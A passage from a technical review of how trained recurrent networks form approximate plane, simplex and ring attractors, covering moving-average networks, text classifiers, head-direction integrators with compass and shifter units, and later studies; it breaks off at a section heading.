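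If the network ran long enough without input, all the states that drift towards the attracting point would end up there, and the network would lose both numbers. But the task only requires it to hold each value for two gaps between pulses, or about a minute at most, and the value changes slots halfway through. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* points out that a fixed point holds a state forever, whereas training covers only a finite time, so one should expect approximate fixed points.

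### Replacing the network with linear pieces

If the slow points explain how the network works, the linear dynamics around them should reproduce its behaviour. To test this, Sussillo and Barak collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰ and used them to build a substitute for the network. At each time step, the substitute

1. finds the slow point x_s closest to the current state x, and the displacement δ = x − x_s;
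2. computes the linear dynamics dδ/dt = J(x_s)δ + F(x_s), where J is the Jacobian;
3. moves the state one small step and starts again.

The term F(x_s) is the slow point's own drift, which would be zero at a true fixed point. The linear approximation is useful only if the displacement δ is large enough for Jδ to exceed this drift and small enough for Jδ to exceed the omitted curvature terms. At q = 10⁻¹⁰, a displacement of 0.1 off the sheet that decays at a rate of 1 per second gives a linear term about 7,000 times larger than the drift, so in practice only the curvature is a concern.

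For each of the 2,000 slow points, they chose a random pulse and ran the full network for the one second that the pulse lasted. They then ran both the full network and the substitute for 20 seconds from the resulting state, and used linear regression to read I₀ and I₁ from each.

| Part of the update | Mean squared difference between substitute and network | As a share of the variance of the pulses |
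|---|---|---|
| Old I₁ becomes new I₀ | 0.074 | 22% |
| Pulse becomes new I₁ | 0.0067 | 2% |

The last column gives a rough scale for comparison, based on the variance of ⅓ for values spread evenly between −1 and 1. The substitute stores the new pulse well but reproduces the shift of the older value only roughly, with a typical error of 0.27. Both errors are much larger than the full network's error of 10⁻⁷ on the task. The linear pieces capture the general mechanism but are too inaccurate to replace the network.

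The test also covers only part of the mechanism. In every trial, the full network processed the pulse, and the substitute replaced it only after the pulse ended. The test therefore shows that linear dynamics approximately describe how the state settles back onto the sheet, but it doesn't explain how the pulse moves the state to the right place, which is the step that requires the network's nonlinearity.

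*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* later found further problems with this kind of approximation. It can be unclear which slow point to use for a given state. On other tasks, the nearest-point method accumulated errors until the simulated trajectory diverged, so it could only be used to predict one step ahead. The paper's alternative trains a second network alongside the first to choose a point for each state, and adds terms to the loss that keep the linear and nonlinear versions close. This gave much smaller errors over whole trajectories on a three-channel memory task. But the extra terms also influence what the original network learns, so the method can't simply be applied to an already trained network.

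Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object to the use of slow points in general, arguing that the cut-offs are subjective and that linear approximations are valid only near true fixed points. Their method starts from a true fixed point and fits a curved surface extending along its slowest directions, with polynomial equations for the motion on that surface. In a 100-unit decision-making network that other researchers had described as having a line attractor, they found that the slow points lay on a curve attached to a stable fixed point. They didn't analyse the moving-average network, but its sheet could be a two-dimensional version of this curve, attached to the point that attracts from both directions. The choice of cut-off would then matter less, and the sheet would still count as an approximate plane attractor on the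 definition used here.

### Adding noise to the weights

An exact plane attractor would need precisely tuned weights. To find out how much the trained network depended on such tuning, Sussillo and Barak added Gaussian noise to every recurrent weight. They tried standard deviations η from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, made 50 noisy copies of the network at each level, and tested every copy on 1,000 random examples.

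They looked most closely at noise of η = 0.006. They drew the starting weights of a 100-unit network with a standard deviation of g/10, where g is a scale factor, so for g near 1 the noise is about 6 per cent of a typical starting weight. In the noisy network they examined, the sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, but q increased at every slow point and a new fixed point appeared away from the sheet. The main effect on performance was that the output drifted between pulses.

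A rough calculation shows why. If V is the matrix of added noise, a slow eigenvalue changes by about ℓ·Vr, where ℓ and r are its left and right eigenvectors. When both are the same unit vector, this change is typically about η in size, ignoring the effect of the units' nonlinearity. An eigenvalue of zero would become about ±0.006 per second, and a difference between two stored values would grow or shrink by nearly a fifth over 30 seconds. The eigenvalues of the fast directions are far enough below zero that a change of this size barely affects them, so states still return to the sheet. Ságodi and colleagues give a general theorem on when such surfaces survive small changes to a network, which a later section applies to rings.

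The mean squared error at this noise level stayed below 0.01 on average. An error of 0.01 is up to 100,000 times the original error, but only 6 per cent of the variance in the correct answers, which are averages of two random pulses and have a variance of ⅙. The noisy network stores the two numbers imprecisely, and most of the original network's precision depended on the exact weights.

### One network and one task

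The experiment shows that training can produce an approximate plane attractor even when neither the architecture nor the loss requires one. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Sussillo and Barak report the results for one trained network. They also didn't vary the number of pulses to be averaged, so the match between two values and two slow directions could be a coincidence. If it isn't, training a network to average three pulses should produce three slow directions.

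The largest follow-up did not include the moving-average task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size, regularisation and random seed. Two of the tasks came from Sussillo and Barak, and the third required the network to add up one of two noisy inputs. The arrangement of fixed points was largely the same across architectures, even though the geometry of the activity varied a lot. This makes it more likely that other networks would form a plane for the moving average, but it isn't a direct test.

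There is also evidence that networks can store a continuous value in other ways. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 400 networks to remember the size of one pulse and compare it with a second pulse after a variable delay. Some networks held each size at a slow point. Others, trained with the same settings, held each size in a different limit cycle. Both kinds performed well on the training examples. The difference showed up in the output only with larger pulses and longer delays, which made the output of a limit-cycle network oscillate. A network could conceivably store two pulses in a similar way, and a single successful run can't rule that out.

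Small details of the task and training can also affect which solution appears. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained over 35,000 networks on tasks that require a delayed response. In their smaller experiments, longer delays, higher learning rates and an added 30-millisecond period after the response each favoured limit cycles over slow points. One network first formed a line of slow points and then replaced it with a limit cycle as training continued. However, these networks only had to produce a response at the right time or remember which of two cues they had seen, so the results may not carry over to networks that remember continuous values.

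Ordinary training seems biased toward slow points on some tasks. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks to add up one of two inputs, and all of them formed lines of slow points. The researchers then trained more networks with a penalty for activity that resembled the first solution. These networks also learned the task, but they used oscillations and had no slow surface.

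A preference for small weights may partly explain why the network has two persistent directions. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies linear networks that have to recall one number after a fixed delay. For delays of at least one unit time constant, the smallest weights that work give a single direction in which activity barely decays. Networks that minimise activity instead pass the number along a chain of directions and amplify it just before it is needed. By analogy, small weights should favour two persistent directions for two numbers, and Sussillo and Barak found two. But their task also favours persistent directions, because the gap between pulses varies randomly from 5 to 30 seconds, and a chain that amplifies the number at one particular moment would be of little use.

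## Text classifiers: triangles, tetrahedra, planes and squares

Recurrent networks that classify texts as positive or negative form an approximate line attractor, as *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* describes. Aitken and colleagues studied tasks with more classes and other kinds of label. They trained three types of gated network, in which learned switches control how much of the old state carries over at each step: the long short-term memory (LSTM), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the simpler update-gate RNN (UGRNN). Each network reads a text word by word and labels it at the end.

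The text classifiers gave many matches between stored values and slow directions, compared with one from the moving-average network. Word counts from the training texts predicted the dimension of the classifiers' attractors before training.

### Why N classes need N − 1 dimensions

A classifier computes a score y_i for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j)

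Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. N scores have N − 1 independent differences. A network can therefore subtract the average from every score, which makes the scores sum to zero. For three classes, the resulting scores lie on a plane, like the resting states of the three-unit network in the first section.

Training doesn't encourage the network to keep the average either. The usual classification loss is −ln p for the correct class, and its derivative with respect to the score y_i is p_i − t_i, where t_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero, so raising or lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss.

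If the N classes are equally common and equally easy to tell apart, the symmetrical arrangement is a simplex whose N corners are all the same distance from each other. It is a line segment for two classes, a filled triangle for three and a solid tetrahedron for four.

Aitken and colleagues found a triangular attractor in networks trained on artificial texts with three classes, where two dimensions captured over 97 per cent of the variance in the activity. They found a tetrahedron in networks trained on AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes. With only three of the news classes (world, sports and business), the shape was again a triangle. For artificial texts with N classes, the dimension stayed close to N − 1 up to ten classes.

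### A sentence on the triangle

Each word pushes the state by an amount that depends on how strongly the word suggests each class. Take the invented headline "Bank announces sponsorship of Olympic final", with invented amounts of evidence:

| Word | Evidence for world, sports, business | Relative scores after the word | Most probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0, 0, 1.5 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | Business, 69% |
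| announces | 1, 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | Business, 69% |
| sponsorship | 0, 1.5, 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | Sports and business, 45% each |
| of | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | Sports and business, 45% each |
| Olympic | 0, 1.5, 0 | −1.5, 1.5, 0 | Sports, 79% |
| final | 0, 1.5, 0 | −2, 2.5, −0.5 | Sports, 94% |

The state starts in the middle of the triangle and moves towards the business corner. "Announces" is equally common in all three classes, so it has no effect. "Sponsorship" moves the state to a point halfway between the business and sports corners, and the last two content words move it towards the sports corner. In a real network the triangle has edges, so further sports words would move the state less and less.

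This works only if the state barely drifts over the length of a text. Aitken and colleagues found that drift is slowest near the corners, so a network should retain strong evidence for one class better than evenly balanced evidence.

### Four classes on a square

One exception was a UGRNN trained on AG News, which formed a square instead of a tetrahedron. A square has one dimension fewer than the N − 1 argument requires, but a linear readout can still pick out each of its four corners. Two dimensions are enough to pick out the winning class from any number of classes. If the classes are arranged around a circle with one readout vector pointing at each, the class whose vector is closest in direction to the state gets the highest score.

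The square loses some of the information about runners-up. Suppose the corners are, in order, A, B, C and D. A text whose evidence is split evenly between A and C puts the state in the centre, and so does a text whose evidence is split evenly between B and D. If the next word slightly favours A over B, the right answer may differ between the two texts, but the network can no longer distinguish them. Keeping all the relative scores therefore takes N − 1 dimensions, though a network can have high accuracy with fewer if such ties are rare.

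### Star ratings: a plane instead of a line

Reviews with one to five stars also fall into five classes, but these classes are ordered. A line attractor could separate them, with one star at one end and five at the other. If s is the position along the line, the score y_k = ks − k²/2 is highest when k is the whole number of stars nearest to s.

Aitken and colleagues instead found a plane for Yelp reviews, with two dimensions capturing over 98 per cent of the variance. One axis corresponds roughly to sentiment, from negative to positive, and the other to intensity, from lukewarm to emphatic.

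The second axis is useful because the loss depends on the probabilities of all five ratings, as well as on which rating is most likely. On a line, a single number fixes all five probabilities, so a clearly mediocre review and one with little information about quality would both have to sit in the middle. The first should get a confident three stars, while the second should get probability spread across all the ratings. With a second coordinate, the network can give them different probabilities.

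### Predicting the dimension from word counts

The plane follows from how words are distributed over the ratings. Here are invented counts of four words in equal numbers of reviews at each rating:

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| awful | 18 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| okay | 4 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 4 |
| table | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

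Aitken and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the word counts for each class, a technique known in text analysis as latent semantic analysis. The decomposition breaks the table of counts into patterns, each consisting of a profile across the classes and a weight for each word. A pattern's singular value measures its size, so the number of large singular values is the number of independent ways words distinguish the classes.

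In the example, first subtract each word's average of 10, because a word that is equally common everywhere can't change the relative scores. "Table" then drops out. The other three rows are exact mixtures of two profiles:

- sentiment, (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), which rises steadily with the rating
- intensity, (2, −1, −2, −1, 2), which is high at both ends and low in the middle

"Great" is 3 times the first pattern plus the second, "awful" is −3 times the first plus the second, and "okay" is −3 times the second. The first two singular values are 13.4 and 12.4, and the rest are zero. The two patterns account for 54 and 46 per cent of the variation, so the predicted dimension is 2.

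Now suppose five unordered classes each have one typical word, which occurs 20 times in its own class and 5 times in each of the others. After the averages are subtracted, there are four singular values of 15 and one of zero, so the predicted dimension is 4. This matches the contrast that Aitken and colleagues report, in which five unordered classes give a four-dimensional simplex and five ordered classes give a plane. The difference comes from the correlations between the labels.

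Word counts leave out word order, so they can't fully describe how a network handles phrases like "not good". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* examines a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the meaning of the next four. The network had a line attractor, with one eigenvalue very close to 1, and separate, faster-decaying directions that carried the effect of the modifiers. Modifiers like these add temporary dimensions to the activity but don't change the dimension of the attractor.

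### Independent labels: squares and cubes

A comment can express several emotions at once, or none. A network that labels emotions therefore gives each label its own yes-or-no probability, which depends only on that label's score. With two labels, adding the same number to both scores changes both probabilities, so the network needs two dimensions, whereas two exclusive classes need one. Each of the two scores can end up high or low, which gives four corners, and Aitken and colleagues found a square. In general, K independent labels should give a K-dimensional hypercube with 2^K corners.

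The same four outcomes (neither label, the first, the second, both) would form a three-dimensional tetrahedron if they were four unrelated classes. They form a two-dimensional square because evidence about one label gives no information about the other. With three labels from GoEmotions, a collection of comments tagged with emotions, the attractor was roughly two-dimensional instead of a cube, probably because some emotions tend to occur together or exclude each other.

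Persistent homology would not distinguish these shapes. Triangles, tetrahedra, squares and cubes are all solid, with no loops or cavities, so they all have Betti numbers 1, 0, 0. Dimension distinguishes a tetrahedron from a square, and the number of corners distinguishes a square from a triangle.

### How regularisation removes dimensions

Regularisation, which usually adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, can change the attractor even when the training texts stay the same. Aitken and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty collapsed a two-dimensional attractor to a line and then to a point. A stronger penalty also flattened a tetrahedron into a square, the shape the UGRNN had formed on AG News.

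A linear network shows why dimensions disappear one at a time. Suppose its state updates as x_(t+1) = Wx_t, with W symmetric. The sum of the squared weights equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. A direction that holds its value has eigenvalue 1, so it adds 1 to the sum. If the penalty is β times the sum, each such direction adds about β to the penalty, however useful it is. Training keeps a direction only if it lowers the classification loss by more than this amount, so the least useful directions should disappear first. At the last stage, only a single resting point remains, and the evidence from early words fades before the text ends.

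The word counts are therefore a prediction for lightly regularised networks.

### Later tests

The closest retest gave a mixed result. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs to recognise what a user wants, such as music or a weather forecast, from a short request. Their main dataset, SNIPS, has seven classes of nearly equal size, so the simplex would have six dimensions. By the 95 per cent threshold, the GRU and the plain RNN with 20 recurrent units used four dimensions, and the LSTM of the same size used five.

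The number of dimensions also varied with the size of the network. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, an earlier study by the same researchers, always found a size that used fewer than six dimensions without losing accuracy. The study used no penalty on the weights, so a penalty can't explain the lower count. Some directions must have carried much less variance than others, because six equally important directions would each carry about 17 per cent, and a 95 per cent threshold would count them all. This is possible because picking the winning class takes fewer than N − 1 dimensions.

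The resting states also differed from a simplex. At the end of a request, the states formed seven clear clusters, each aligned with the readout vector of its class, but the search for slow points found only three to five stable points and some saddles. This is weaker evidence against a continuum than it seems. The search kept only points where the optimiser had converged, which can reduce even a good approximate continuous attractor to a few points, as with the drifting ring.

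One GRU had three stable points, three saddles with one unstable direction and one saddle with two. A triangle with slow drift towards its corners would have exactly this pattern, with a stable point at each corner, a saddle on each edge and the last saddle in the middle. The average distances of these three groups from the origin (4.71, 4.27 and 3.29) are in the right order for a triangle. However, the activity of a GRU of this size had five dimensions. If the triangle is real, the other directions probably hold information only briefly. That may be enough for short requests such as "What is the weather forecast for Garrison", because even an eigenvalue of 0.9 preserves about half of the first word's effect over seven words. Comparing the time constants with the length of the requests would answer this question.

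Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also trained a GRU on ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in which almost 74 per cent of the examples belong to one class. For the 16 classes they analysed, the activity had 9 dimensions instead of the 15 predicted by N − 1. Common classes had well-separated clusters, while most of the rare ones merged into a single dense region. The network never correctly identified the class "meal", which had six training examples. The lower dimension contradicts N − 1 as a general rule but fits the idea behind it, because a class with very few examples contributes little to the loss, so training does little to maintain a direction for it.

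Other recent studies look for similar shapes in networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence. The sequences come from a hidden process that moves between several states, and a good predictor has to track the probability of each state. These probabilities sum to 1, so for N states they lie in a simplex with N − 1 dimensions. The hidden state keeps changing, unlike the topic of a news article, so the network should gradually discard old evidence, and a simplex in its activity need not be an attractor.

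In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai found the predicted geometry in LSTMs, GRUs and plain RNNs, including for a process with three hidden states. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues studied a larger version of the choice between a square and a tetrahedron by combining five independent processes. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. In small plain RNNs, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. In larger plain RNNs the variance was spread more smoothly over many dimensions, and in LSTMs this began at a smaller size, but both were still closer to tracking each process separately than to tracking every combination.

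The newest architecture in these tests is Mamba, a recurrent network whose update rule depends on the current input. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a Mamba network that tracked a process with five hidden states formed five clusters, one for each state, like the corners of a four-dimensional simplex. The largest principal component carried 21.9 per cent of the variance, close to the 25 per cent expected if four directions shared it equally. In an LSTM trained on the same task, one component carried 92.3 per cent of the variance, and the network's activity contained almost no information about how uncertain the prediction should be. LSTMs did form the right shapes in the work of Riechers, Elliott and Shai, so this failure probably reflects the training procedure or the task more than a limit of the architecture.

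## Networks that integrate turning speed: a ring with a mechanism to rotate it

Unlike the surfaces in the moving-average network and the text classifiers, the range of possible headings has no edges, so a network that tracks heading should form a ring. It also needs a way to convert turning speed into movement around that ring, and pushing the state in one fixed direction can't do this. Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, trained a network on this task from random weights, then cut groups of connections to find out which held the heading and which rotated it.

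### The task

The network has 100 units, whose firing rates lie between 0 and 1. Two inputs give it the sine and cosine of the starting heading. After that it receives only a turning speed, positive for anticlockwise and negative for clockwise, and at every step it has to output the sine and cosine of the current heading. A trial has 500 steps of 25 milliseconds, or 12.5 seconds. The average turning speed is about 100° per second, roughly the same as in rats and flies. The heading therefore turns through about 1,250° per trial, counting both directions, and often crosses 0°, where a line attractor from 0° to 360° would end.

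Cueva and colleagues trained every weight and bias, and the only restriction on the wiring was that no unit could connect to itself. The loss was the squared error of the output plus a penalty on high firing rates. However, the output format favours a ring, because the readout is linear and its two outputs can trace a circle only if the firing rates trace some kind of loop. Training still had to produce a loop that persists without input and a mechanism to rotate it.

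### Compass units and shifters

After training, 12 units never fired, perhaps because of the penalty on firing rates. The other 88 fell into three groups:

- compass units, which prefer a particular heading and respond little to turning speed
- anticlockwise shifters, which also prefer a heading but fire more during anticlockwise turns
- clockwise shifters, which do the same for clockwise turns

Within each group, the preferred headings cover the circle fairly evenly, so each group has a bump of activity at any moment. The units had no pronounced tuning of this kind before training.

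Cueva and colleagues revealed the wiring by sorting the units by group and preferred heading. Compass units excite others with similar preferred headings and inhibit those with opposite ones, the arrangement modellers had long built by hand. The shifters' connections are offset, like those of the extra copies in the hand-built ring network from the first section. A clockwise shifter excites compass units whose preferred headings lie clockwise of its own and inhibits those on the anticlockwise side. Anticlockwise shifters have the mirror-image pattern.

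### How the shifters rotate the bump

A simplified ring shows why this works. Label each compass unit by its preferred heading θ, with angles increasing anticlockwise, and let the bump be A cos(θ − φ), where φ is the stored heading. Each group of shifters has its own copy of the bump and sends it back to the compass units displaced by an angle δ. If the anticlockwise group does this with strength a and the clockwise group with strength c, the compass units receive

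a cos(θ − φ − δ) + c cos(θ − φ + δ) = (a + c) cos δ cos(θ − φ) + (a − c) sin δ sin(θ − φ)

The first term on the right has the same shape as the bump and helps to sustain it. The second term adds activity on the anticlockwise side of the peak and removes it on the clockwise side if a is larger than c. With a time constant τ, this moves the bump at a speed of

dφ/dt = (a − c) sin δ / (τA)

While the head is still, a equals c and the two pushes cancel. An anticlockwise turn raises a and lowers c, so the compass units just ahead of the peak gain activity and those just behind lose it. As the peak moves, the compass units pass its new position on to the shifters, so the push moves with the bump and always points the right way round the ring. With τ = 0.25 seconds (the value in the trained network), A = 1 and an invented offset of 60°, the simplified ring behaves like this:

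| Situation | a | c | Movement of the bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head still | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Anticlockwise turn | 0.75 | 0.25 | 99° per second anticlockwise |
| Head still, clockwise shifters cut | 0.5 | 0 | 99° per second anticlockwise |
| Head still, both groups cut | 0 | 0 | None, if the compass units can sustain the bump alone |

Only the difference between the two shifter groups has to follow the turning speed. Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, write the velocity-dependent input to a shifter group as g(|ω|) + kω, where ω is the turning velocity and k has opposite signs for the two groups. The part g depends on speed but not direction, so it is the same for both groups and cancels in the difference. Both groups can therefore become more active during a turn, as Mei and colleagues found in flies and zebrafish.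 But in the trained network, the shifters for the opposite direction became nearly silent during a turn.

Adding input ahead of the bump and removing it behind also moves the bump with little input energy, defined as the input's squared strength summed over time. Kulkarni, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships*. In a hand-built ring of 25 units, the change that needed the least energy was a small rotation of the bump, and the best input for a larger rotation had the same ahead-and-behind pattern. Rotation needs little energy because activity doesn't decay along a continuous attractor. For networks with symmetric connections, their formula gives an energy of 1/T for a unit displacement along a direction with eigenvalue 0, where T is the time available. With T = 10, that is 0.1, compared with 2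 for a direction with eigenvalue −1.

### Cutting the connections

Cueva and colleagues tested the roles of the three groups by setting their outgoing connections to zero in the middle of a trial. With the head still, the results were:

| Connections cut | Result |
|---|---|
| From clockwise shifters | All three bumps drift anticlockwise |
| From anticlockwise shifters | All three bumps drift clockwise |
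| From both groups of shifters | The compass units keep a stable bump |
| From compass units | All three bumps disappear, and the heading is lost |

The drift after cutting one group is the best evidence that the groups push against each other even at rest. If the shifters worked only during turns, cutting one group with the head still would have had no effect. Cutting both groups left the bump stable, which shows that the memory is held in the connections among the compass units.

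When the compass units' connections were restored, a bump formed again without external input. The wiring therefore generates a bump by itself, but this doesn't mean the network kept the original heading.

The effects of lesions during steady turns fit the same account. Cutting the clockwise shifters badly impaired clockwise rotation and made anticlockwise rotation faster. In the simplified ring, the same cut during an anticlockwise turn would raise a − c from 0.5 to 0.75. During a clockwise turn of equal speed, it would leave only the weak anticlockwise push, so the bump would move slowly anticlockwise.

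These tests are stronger evidence of what each group does than the tuning and wiring are. But the published traces are examples from individual trials, and Cueva and colleagues don't report how fast the bump drifts when the compass units are on their own.

### Is the ring an attractor?

To examine the memory, Cueva and colleagues ran 180 trials with different starting headings, a turning speed of zero and noise in the units. Every trial began from the same network state. The activity quickly moved out to a circle, at a position that depended on the heading, and stayed near the circle. Two principal components explained 91 per cent of the variance. Some of the remaining 9 per cent may come from the shape of the activity bump rather than from noise, because a bump that isn't shaped like a cosine bends the ring out of the plane.

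When the turning speed was not zero, the state moved along the same circle. The network therefore updates the heading by moving between the states that store it, as the integrators in the first section do.

This is good evidence for at least an approximate ring attractor. The states persist without any input that favours one heading, and they resist noise. However, the published plots show trajectories but not speeds or eigenvalues, so we can't tell from them whether the ring is a true continuum or a set of closely spaced fixed points.

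### Training on slow or fast turns

The mix of compass units and shifters depends on how fast the agent turns in training. Cueva and colleagues trained more networks with smaller or larger random changes in speed. Networks trained on slow turns had more compass units, which are tuned to heading and barely to speed. Those trained on fast turns had fewer compass units and more shifters, and their units responded more steeply to speed.

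The formula for the bump's speed suggests a reason. A faster turn needs a larger difference between a and c, but no unit's firing rate can exceed 1 and the loss penalises high rates, so one way to get a stronger push is to use more shifters. When turns are slow, small errors in keeping the bump stationary matter more, so having more compass units helps. Cueva and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they didn't test it separately, for example by fixing the number of shifters and measuring the top speed.

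So the same variable can lead to different internal arrangements. Heading is circular in every case, but its topology doesn't determine how many units should store it and how many should update it.

### A ring with a separate control population

Kononov, Tiselko and colleagues (2025), in *Population coding and self-organized ring attractors in recurrent neural networks*, trained a larger network of 800 units on a similar task. They divided the units in advance into 400 input units, which received the speed, and 400 output units, which had to represent the position. Each input unit responded most to a particular speed. They also assigned each output unit a position on the circle, and the loss rewarded activity in units whose positions were near the correct one.

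Training set the connections within and between the populations. Those among the output units formed a band of strong weights between neighbours, as in a ring attractor. One training rule probably helped by replacing the weights of any unit that stayed silent with the average of its neighbours' weights. This makes neighbouring units more alike and favours a smooth ring. Cueva and colleagues did not use such a rule and left 12 units silent.

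Kononov and colleagues separated the input and output populations to test each one alone, starting each with bumps in five places. Bumps in the input population died away quickly. Those in the output population lasted much longer but eventually decayed too, so the output population alone is a weaker memory than a ring of resting states.

The loop between the populations seems to store part of the memory. A network trained without connections from the output population back to the input population could still integrate to some degree, but its bump drifted and its position estimate soon became inaccurate. When isolated, its output population also lost its bumps sooner. The signal from input to output looked almost the same in both networks, which suggests the forward connections move the bump and the feedback helps keep it stable.

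It is unclear how the network without feedback moves the bump, because its input population gets no information about the bump's position and can't send a push that follows it. At each speed, the control signal most strongly drives a different set of output units, and these sets seem to be scattered around the ring. Some output units could act as shifters if they fire only when they get both this drive and input from the bump. Kononov and colleagues didn't test this.

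They shuffled the order of the output units, and integration failed. They take this as proof that the control signal must line up with the ring. I agree that it must, but the test rules out few alternatives, because nearly any random rearrangement of a trained network's units would break the network.

### Learning with vision as the teacher

Cueva's and Kononov's networks both learned from an external error signal. Vafidis, Owald and colleagues (2022), in *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models*, used a rule that each simulated neuron could apply with information available at its own synapses. Their model of the fly's compass has 60 compass cells. Vision tells these cells the true heading during training, and the other inputs learn to predict what vision says. The weight from a sending cell changes by

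Δw = η [f(V_a) − f(pV_d)] P

Here f(V_a) is the receiving cell's actual firing rate, set mainly by vision, and f(pV_d) is the rate predicted from its compass-cell and shifter inputs. P is the signal arriving from the sending cell, η is the learning rate and p is a constant. When the prediction is too low, the rule strengthens the active connections.

Vafidis and colleagues built in much of the structure. They arranged the compass cells in a ring, created one group of shifters for each turning direction and fixed the connections from compass cells to shifters. The model learned the connections among compass cells and those from shifters back to compass cells. Local excitation appeared first. After a clear bump formed, the shifters' offset connections developed, with excitation in their own direction and inhibition in the other, much as in Cueva's network. Because two such different learning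 methods led to the same offsets, the offsets are less likely to be a quirk of backpropagation.

After about 20 simulated hours of learning, the model could integrate turning speed in darkness. Most of its errors after 60 seconds were under 60°, and the bump followed the head at nearly the correct speed up to 500° per second. When Vafidis and colleagues removed the longest-range excitation from the shifters, integration got worse only for fast turns. This fits the simplified ring, where a larger offset, up to 90°, moves the bump further for the same difference in input.

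In the intact model, the bump didn't move at all during turns slower than about 30° per second. The 60 cells share headings in pairs, so the ring has only 30 separate resting places, 12° apart, and a weak push can't move the bump from one to the next. With 120 or 240 cells, the problem disappeared. The same resting places make the memory stable. Without a push, the bump stayed put for the full three minutes tested.

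The model also learned the correct ratio of bump speed to head speed. When Vafidis and colleagues made the visual scene turn at a different rate from the head, the model adjusted its weights and performed very well at ratios from 0.25 to 4.5.

### Training on a fly's wiring

Researchers can also take the wiring from a real animal and train only the connection strengths. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) did this with wiring diagrams from four flies. The networks had to hold a heading without turning-speed input, which tests the ring but not the mechanism that rotates it. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3° to 1.6° after 40 steps, and 31 of those met the criteria for a ring attractor. Changing all the weights by 1 per cent raised the error to between 10° and 28° in the networks tested.

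Their pilot networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring could also hold a heading, although the ring became a distorted loop. But in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) found that a fly model needs the real wiring to sustain a bump. The results probably differ because Liu adjusted physiological parameters rather than training a gain for each neuron, and training enough gains can make up for poor wiring.

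| Network | Built in | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cueva and colleagues | Sine and cosine format of the starting heading and output | All weights, which produced the unit types, the ring wiring and the shifters |
| Kononov and colleagues | The two populations, and a position for each output unit | The recurrent weights, which produced the ring wiring and the control signal |
| Vafidis and colleagues | The ring layout, the shifter groups and their inputs | Connections among compass cells and from shifters to compass cells |
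| Yad and Nabila | Which neurons connect, with how many synapses, and whether they excite or inhibit | Gains, biases, cue inputs and readout |

### A ring against a folded line

None of these studies tested tracking a circular variable on a surface of the wrong shape. Brownell (2026), in *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks*, came close with a counting task. The network stores the digits 0 to 9 as bumps in different places, and has to move from each digit to the next and from 9 back to 0. Brownell designed two layouts by hand, a ring and a line folded back and forth, and trained the transitions with a local learning rule. The network received no input like turning speed.

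| Layout | Accuracy at 40 steps | Accuracy at 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ring, no counting practice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Folded line | 1.000 | 0.880 |
| Folded line, no counting practice | 0.945 | 0.840 |

A network could pass the short test with only a brief pulse of activity at the right place. The long test ignored the first eight steps after a transition, so the new digit had to persist. In this test, the folded line's errors were concentrated at its breaks, especially in the step from 9 to 0, which are at opposite ends of the line. If each digit came up equally often, failing only at that step would give an accuracy of 0.9, so some other transitions must have failed too.

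Brownell describes brief pulses as the default result of gradient descent. The experiments used a local rule and a search over settings, so they don't support a claim that broad. They do show that a high score soon after a transition is poor evidence for an attractor.

A ring wasn't always enough either. With an extra gating signal that could delay transitions, the ring without counting practice scored only 0.365 in the long test. When Brownell trained steps in both directions, even the ring failed. Bumps stuck in place or landed one digit off, and one direction often came to dominate the other. Brownell concludes that this fits the classical view of such networks, in which the attractor stores the value and a separate signal has to move it.

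## Many networks trained on one angle: how exact is the ring?

Activity in Cueva and colleagues' network settled on a circle, but their plots didn't show whether every point on the circle was a resting state. Some points almost certainly weren't, because an exact ring attractor needs perfectly tuned weights. Ságodi and colleagues trained many networks to hold one angle and measured how the state drifts around the ring. Most of the rings had separate stable points with saddles between them, and the state drifted slowly away from the saddles toward the stable points.

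### Why almost any change breaks a continuum

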